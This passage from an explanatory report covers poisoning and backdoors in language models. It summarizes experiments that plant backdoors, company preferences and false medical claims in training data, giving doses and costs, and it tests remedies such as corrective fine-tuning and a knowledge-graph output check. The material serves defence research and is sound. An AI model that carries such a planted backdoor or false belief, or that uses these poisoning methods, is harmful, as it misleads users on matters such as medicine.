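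After the same kind of backdoor was planted in GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning, about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For comparison, the success rate of a different backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, which made the model comply with harmful requests, fell to nearly zero after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples that didn't target it.

The corrective examples didn't have to contain the trigger, but the researchers had to know that the planted behavior was answering in German. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

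A developer who suspects that a model has learned a false belief about the clinic could write 100 questions and answers that give the clinic's correct license status. This would take far less work than adding 2,200 pages to a pretraining set. But Souly and colleagues tested backdoors rather than false beliefs, and the developer would need a trustworthy source to write the answers.

### Company preferences before and after fine-tuning

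Graf and colleagues used company comparisons to test how ordinary fine-tuning affects a planted belief. For each of the three pairs of competitors, they wrote 60 short passages that favored one company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

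The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean safety and chat conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often each poisoned model preferred the favored company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
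| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the lowest dose shifted the largest model almost four times as much as it shifted the smallest model. That dose is a fixed percentage, so it came to about 520,000 poisoned tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the absolute amount of poison matters more than the percentage.

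The passages in this table were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. When the speaker labels were removed, making the text look more like an ordinary web page, the highest dose shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and −0.3 points after.

General clean data removed most of a planted belief in this experiment, unlike in the Nightshade experiment. One possible reason is that the models had read plenty of honest text about Boeing and Airbus and could fall back on it. A model that has read 50 honest pages about a clinic and 250 false ones has much less to fall back on. But this explanation is a guess, and an experiment on six well-known companies can't show what happens with rare entities. The results for well-known companies also don't all agree, since the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training.

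### False medical articles

Trusted data was less effective against planted medical claims. Alber and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles, for less than $100 per 50,000, and mixed them into the training data of several models. They trained six models with 1.3 billion parameters on data that was 0.5% or 1.0% false, with the false articles covering general medicine, medications or neurosurgery. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on smaller shares of false data. People then reviewed the models' text for harmful statements.

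The lowest dose with a significant effect was 0.001% of tokens. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this dose consisted of 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, or 1 million of 100 billion tokens, and it increased harmful content by 4.8%. The attack had some effect even though vaccines are widely discussed and the data therefore included many clean examples. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

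Alber and colleagues tried three remedies on the 4-billion-parameter models. They took a model whose training data was 0.1% false text and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 16,407 medical questions and answers. With the model trained on 0.001% false text, they tried adding an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, and separately gave it the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content.

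The researchers acknowledge that these tests were rough. The models had no training in following instructions or using supplied text, and an assistant with that training might do better. Still, the fine-tuning result suggests that trusted data from the right field may not be enough, because 16,407 answers covering all of medicine may include very few about the poisoned subject.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

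A developer can also leave the false information in the model and try to keep it from reaching users. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases.

Alber and colleagues built such a check with a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Their graph, BIOS, had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts, which software had extracted from PubMed. The check has four steps:

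1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and puts them into the same three-part form.
2. An embedding model matches each part to the closest entry in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. A claim passes if the graph contains the matched fact, and counts as harmful if it doesn't.
4. If the claim contains a negation, such as "does not treat", the software reverses the result.

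The check found 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It would be less precise in real use. Those figures and its overall accuracy of 78.1% imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged roughly 56% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of a real assistant's answers were harmful, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged answers would be harmful.

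Many of these errors probably come from gaps in the graph. In a simulated test, the researchers took true claims directly from the graph and scrambled some of them to make false ones. The check found 98.8% of the false claims and flagged no true ones. They also tried a graph with more gaps, replacing BIOS with UMLS, a large medical vocabulary with many synonyms but few other relationships. For instance, UMLS has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

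| Result for whole passages | BIOS | UMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| Flagged passages that were harmful | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| Harmless passages flagged (calculated) | 56% | 92% |

The check with UMLS caught slightly more harmful passages only because it flagged nearly everything. Its precision was barely above the roughly 71% that flagging every passage would have given.

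### Entities the graph lacks

A medical knowledge graph has no entry for a local clinic, so the check would flag both "the clinic has a license" and "the clinic has lost its license", or the negation rule might arbitrarily reverse one of them. Step 2 could also match the missing name to the nearest entry. A false claim about a new drug might then pass because it is true of an older drug with a similar name. Alber and colleagues reduced such errors by preferring exact matches, but an entity missing from the graph has no exact match.

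It would be safer to add a third result, "not covered", for names without a close match. The assistant could then say that it couldn't verify the claim. This wouldn't correct anything about the clinic, but it would keep the check from blocking true answers about subjects outside the graph.

The developer could also run the check on training documents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening of training data at this scale as impractical, which makes an automatic check attractive. Suppose a rare drug in the graph has 50 honest pages and 250 planted ones. At the error rates for BIOS, about 22 honest and 20 planted pages would remain, lowering the planted share from 83% to 48%. But the check would also remove more than half of the honest pages. If the drug were missing from the graph, the check might remove nearly all 300 pages.

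How well this defense works therefore depends on whether the reference covers the subject, not on how many training documents are about it. A rare disease with 50 web pages may have a thorough entry in a medical database. For the clinic, a government register of licenses would be a better reference than any medical graph. One current entry there could settle the question for which 2,200 pages were added, provided the software finds the entry for the correct St. Mary's.
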